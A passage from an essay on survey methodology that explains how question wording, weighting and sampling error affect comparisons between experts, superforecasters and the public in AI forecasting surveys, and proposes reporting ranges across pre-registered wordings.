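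For the same reason, an interaction doesn't show why one group reacts more strongly than another. If wording affected superforecasters less than the public, the cause might be forecasting skill or the extra hour they typically spent on each LEAP survey.

### Bounds across reasonable wordings

Researchers can average the results of several wordings, as AI Impacts does with its two formats, but the average depends on the weights they choose. In the invented example, the gap between the public and experts is 6 points with equal weights and 4.2 points if wording 1 gets four times the weight of wording 2. Without a reason to trust one wording more, there is no basis for treating either figure as closer to the real gap.

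Reporting the whole range avoids that choice. In the example, the public is 3 to 9 points above the experts, so the order of the groups is the same under both wordings, even though the size of the gap changes. If a third reasonable wording put the public 2 points below the experts, the range would run from −2 to 9, and the order would depend on the wording. The medians for AI subjective experience by 2100 have this problem, since the researchers look more confident in one format and the public in the other.

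The range must also allow for sampling error. If LEAP split its 231 experts and 706 members of the public between two wordings, a measured gap of 3 points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 6.2. Because that interval includes zero, the public's lead would be uncertain under that wording, however large it was under the other. With twice as many people in each group, the interval would run from about 0.8 to 5.2, which excludes zero. Showing that the order holds under both wordings is much easier than estimating the interaction exactly, because it only requires every gap to be clearly on the same side of zero.

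Bounds cover only the wordings tested, and people can disagree about which wordings are reasonable. A researcher who wants a stable order can leave out a wording that would change it, and a critic can add a strange one for the opposite reason. Researchers could limit both problems by publishing the list of wordings before collecting answers, preferably after asking critics such as Bouchard and titotal to propose some.
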